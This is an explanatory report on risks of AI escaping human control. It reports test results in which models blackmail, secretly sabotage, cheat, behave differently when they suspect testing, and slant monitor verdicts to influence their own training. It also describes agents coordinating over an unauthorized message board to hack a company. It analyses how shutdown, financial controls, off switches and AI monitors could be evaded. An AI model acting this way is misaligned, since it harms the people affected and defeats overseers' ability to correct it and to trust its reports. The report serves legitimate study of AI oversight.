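These experiments show that some models will break a clear rule when it helps them finish a task, and which conditions make this more likely. None of the experiments involved a plan that would take months or need money, allies and machinery, and they fall far short of showing that a model would plan to take over a country.

These failure rates can overstate or understate the risk. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 tests, searched for scenarios in which models failed, so its high rates don't describe ordinary use. Its low rates are weak evidence of safety, because it ran each scenario only 20 times per model. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten has about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. If an agent did something terrible once in a million tasks, a test with a few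 thousand runs would almost certainly miss it, but at ten million tasks a day the agent would do it about ten times a day.

Models may also recognize when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, which makes it harder to test models before release. In the 2025 blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably a test. But models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged its team's work in 7 of the 12 runs where it suspected a test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't.

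Large plans are harder to test for, because a system that was waiting until it could win would behave well in every earlier test, as would a system with no such plan. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look inside the model, which they have begun to do. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity. It detected signs that the model was thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. A monitor for plans against humanity would be much harder to check, because nobody has a confirmed example to test it on.

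### Would AI systems act together?

Copies of one model have had the same training, so they may make the same choice without talking to each other. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a quiz in which each copy knew only some of the answers. A copy could get the rest from another copy's notes only if both had happened to choose the same place to leave and look for them. The rules usually forbade getting answers this way. Averaged over five models, copies got and used a missing answer in 17% of possible cases when there were two copies and in 56% when there were 128.

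More capable models did not share answers more often, and mixed groups of two models shared less than the average of the two models alone. With 16 copies, the ban on sharing reduced it in 8 of 14 models. The ban completely stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from sharing answers, which it did readily without the ban. These results support the hope that a mixture of models is safer than a million copies of one, at least when the models can't communicate with each other.

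OpenAI's agents have already coordinated outside an experiment. In July 2026 they used an unauthorized message board to organize a several-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR (2026), which sent investigators to OpenAI. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were trying to get past a common hacking test. So hundreds of agents can work together against an outside company without anyone telling them to, but the goal in this case was small and temporary.

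A plan to gain power would require agents to cooperate for much longer, and several things would make that difficult. Agents have different instructions, even when they are copies of the same model. One copy may look for fraud at a bank while another works for the person committing it. Communication doesn't always help. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) describes simple games in which Llama 4 agents often did slightly better when they couldn't talk. That model is now old, though, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly communicated well enough to work together.

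Copies of a model can also act differently in identical situations. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on another AI model and interfered with it in 19 of 20 runs. It hid this in 11 of those runs and told its team in the other eight. If ten copies each had an independent 55% chance of acting secretly, all ten would do so only about once in 400 attempts. One of them would probably reveal a conspiracy very quickly. A future model with more settled goals might act more consistently, and then the usual weakness of large conspiracies, that somebody talks, would offer much less protection.

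### How defenses weaken as AI spreads

Switching off the power is the most reliable defense while a system runs on one company's computers. An operator can stop an agent in seconds and a data center in minutes. A shutdown gets harder once copies run at many companies in several countries, because all of them have to act at about the same time. It also causes more disruption as other services come to depend on the same computers. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centers in Virginia interrupted Snapchat, Venmo and the British bank Lloyds for hours, and shutting down such a site on purpose would cause similar trouble. An early failure would probably give clear warning, because engineers would notice a system that was still running after they tried to stop it, but they might miss a single copy on a computer that nobody was checking.

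Cutting off funds works well against an AI agent that depends on one account, because a bank can freeze that account. It works less well against an AI system that runs a large, lawful company, because freezing the company's accounts would also stop payments to thousands of employees and suppliers. People would also get less early warning than they would from an AI system that steals, because there would be no theft victims to complain.

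Identity checks on payments give investigators a person to question. The checks do little against small operations, because an AI system with one willing human partner can pass them. They hinder large operations more, because those need many partners, any of whom might go to the police. If each partner could hold five accounts without attracting attention, 10,000 accounts would require 2,000 partners. But the checks don't protect against an agent that has its employer's permission to spend, which is how most agents will get their money.

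An off switch on a robot works if somebody can reach it. Five people in a workshop can switch off five robots in seconds. In a warehouse with 500 robots, the same five people would each have to switch off 100, which takes 50 minutes at 30 seconds per robot. One emergency stop for the whole building would be faster, but anyone who gained control of it could halt the business. Humanoids are harder to switch off safely because, unlike robots on wheels, they fall over when they lose power, perhaps onto somebody. Makers therefore have a reason to let software lower the robot to the floor first, but then the switch depends on the software that people are trying to stop. If a robot ignored its off switch, people would at least have an obvious warning, and this would probably happen first at a site with only a few robots.

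Other AI systems could watch far more activity than people can. Vaid found that an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the cheats went on to cheat too. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

But AI reviewers can have preferences of their own. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused in every case, for example because it objected to mass surveillance, so the correct answer was no. When the prompt said that this answer would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time. The rate was 28% when the prompt didn't mention this consequence. When the prompt did mention it but the researchers defined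 the question more strictly, the rate fell from 86% to 7%, though the model then often declined to answer. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1%. The researchers had chosen cases that involve Claude models' preferences, so other models might fail on other cases.

Monitoring by AI therefore weakens most when the monitor and the agents share the same values, or when there is too much work for people to recheck. Of all these defenses, it also gives the least warning when it fails, because a false report looks like a normal one. Random checks help with common errors, since people who recheck 100 reports will almost certainly discover that a monitor is wrong one time in ten. But they will almost certainly miss the errors if the monitor is wrong only once in 10,000 reports, on the few that matter most.

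Police and armies can enter a building, cut its cables and destroy its machines. The United States has about 700,000 state and local police officers. They would outnumber 10,000 hijacked humanoid robots by 70 to 1, but 10 million hijacked robots would outnumber them by about 14 to 1. Armies have much heavier weapons, so numbers alone wouldn't defeat them. Relying on AI for their drones, communications and intelligence reports would weaken them more than being outnumbered. Armies also can't easily raid a data center in another country, especially a country with nuclear weapons. People couldn't miss a failed raid, but by then most of the other defenses would have failed too.

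Warnings are useful only if people interpret them correctly. Investigators first thought that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR put the number at roughly 700 in a review published more than six weeks after the attack. In this case the delay did little harm, because OpenAI still controlled the computers.

### The rules in December 2026

Most of the rules apply to the companies that develop AI, and many are voluntary. The main American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Outside auditors could catch problems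 that a company might overlook on purpose, but the accord is not a law.

Congress has three major proposals before it, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much more they would do:

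- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

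The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the dangers discussed here, because a model can do harm while a company is using it internally, before release. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to the company testing them.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact is only a proposal so far. The European Union's code of practice, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition does not cover the robots, accounts and employees the model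 may be directing.

Other laws cover robots and payments, though most were not written with AI agents in mind. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires emergency stops on most machines and lets a supervisor stop self-driving ones remotely. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze the coins when they receive a lawful order. Banks already have to identify their customers. These laws affect an AI agent through whoever made the robot or owns the account, so they are weakest when that person or company is happy with what the agent is doing.

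### Does control depend mainly on human institutions?

Some researchers think the strength of human institutions matters more than how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor make one version of this argument in their case for limiting AI's power. Chin and colleagues make another, in which people need four things to stay in control: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of observing, deciding and acting; enough different ways to respond when something goes wrong, which engineers call requisite variety; and an organization whose parts work toward roughly the same goals.

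A city that lets an AI system run its waterworks stays in control of its water if the council can still change the plan, independent sensors measure the water, engineers can work the valves by hand, and the contractor doesn't profit from hiding faults. If the city dismisses the engineers and removes the sensors, even a mediocre system can leave it without safe water. Chin and colleagues therefore argue that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, and that they might keep control of what they care about even without direct control of the AI. Barrett and colleagues add that accidents can happen even when every part, including the AI, works as its designers intended, because the parts can interact in dangerous ways.

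Vaid's experiments partly support this view. The same model cheated rarely or nearly always depending on what the system around it had accepted, and a single warning prevented most of the cheating. A manager could make either change without changing the model. But Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in the same conditions, so which model was used also made a large difference.

Institutions and AI ability are also less separate than this view implies. A more capable system could persuade the council, write the engineers' reports and make the contractor rich. It could also develop faster than the institutions meant to restrain it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the pace METR has measured, mostly on software tasks, continued, the length of the tasks AI can complete would double five times in that time, from 27 hours of a skilled person's work to 864 hours,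 or about five months full-time.

Institutions can move much faster after a disaster. Regulators didn't ground the Boeing 737 Max after its first crash, which killed 189 people. When a second one crashed five months later, in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the plane within days, and it stayed out of American service for 20 months. AI systems could be harder to stop, because regulators might not know which ones to shut down and the systems might copy themselves.
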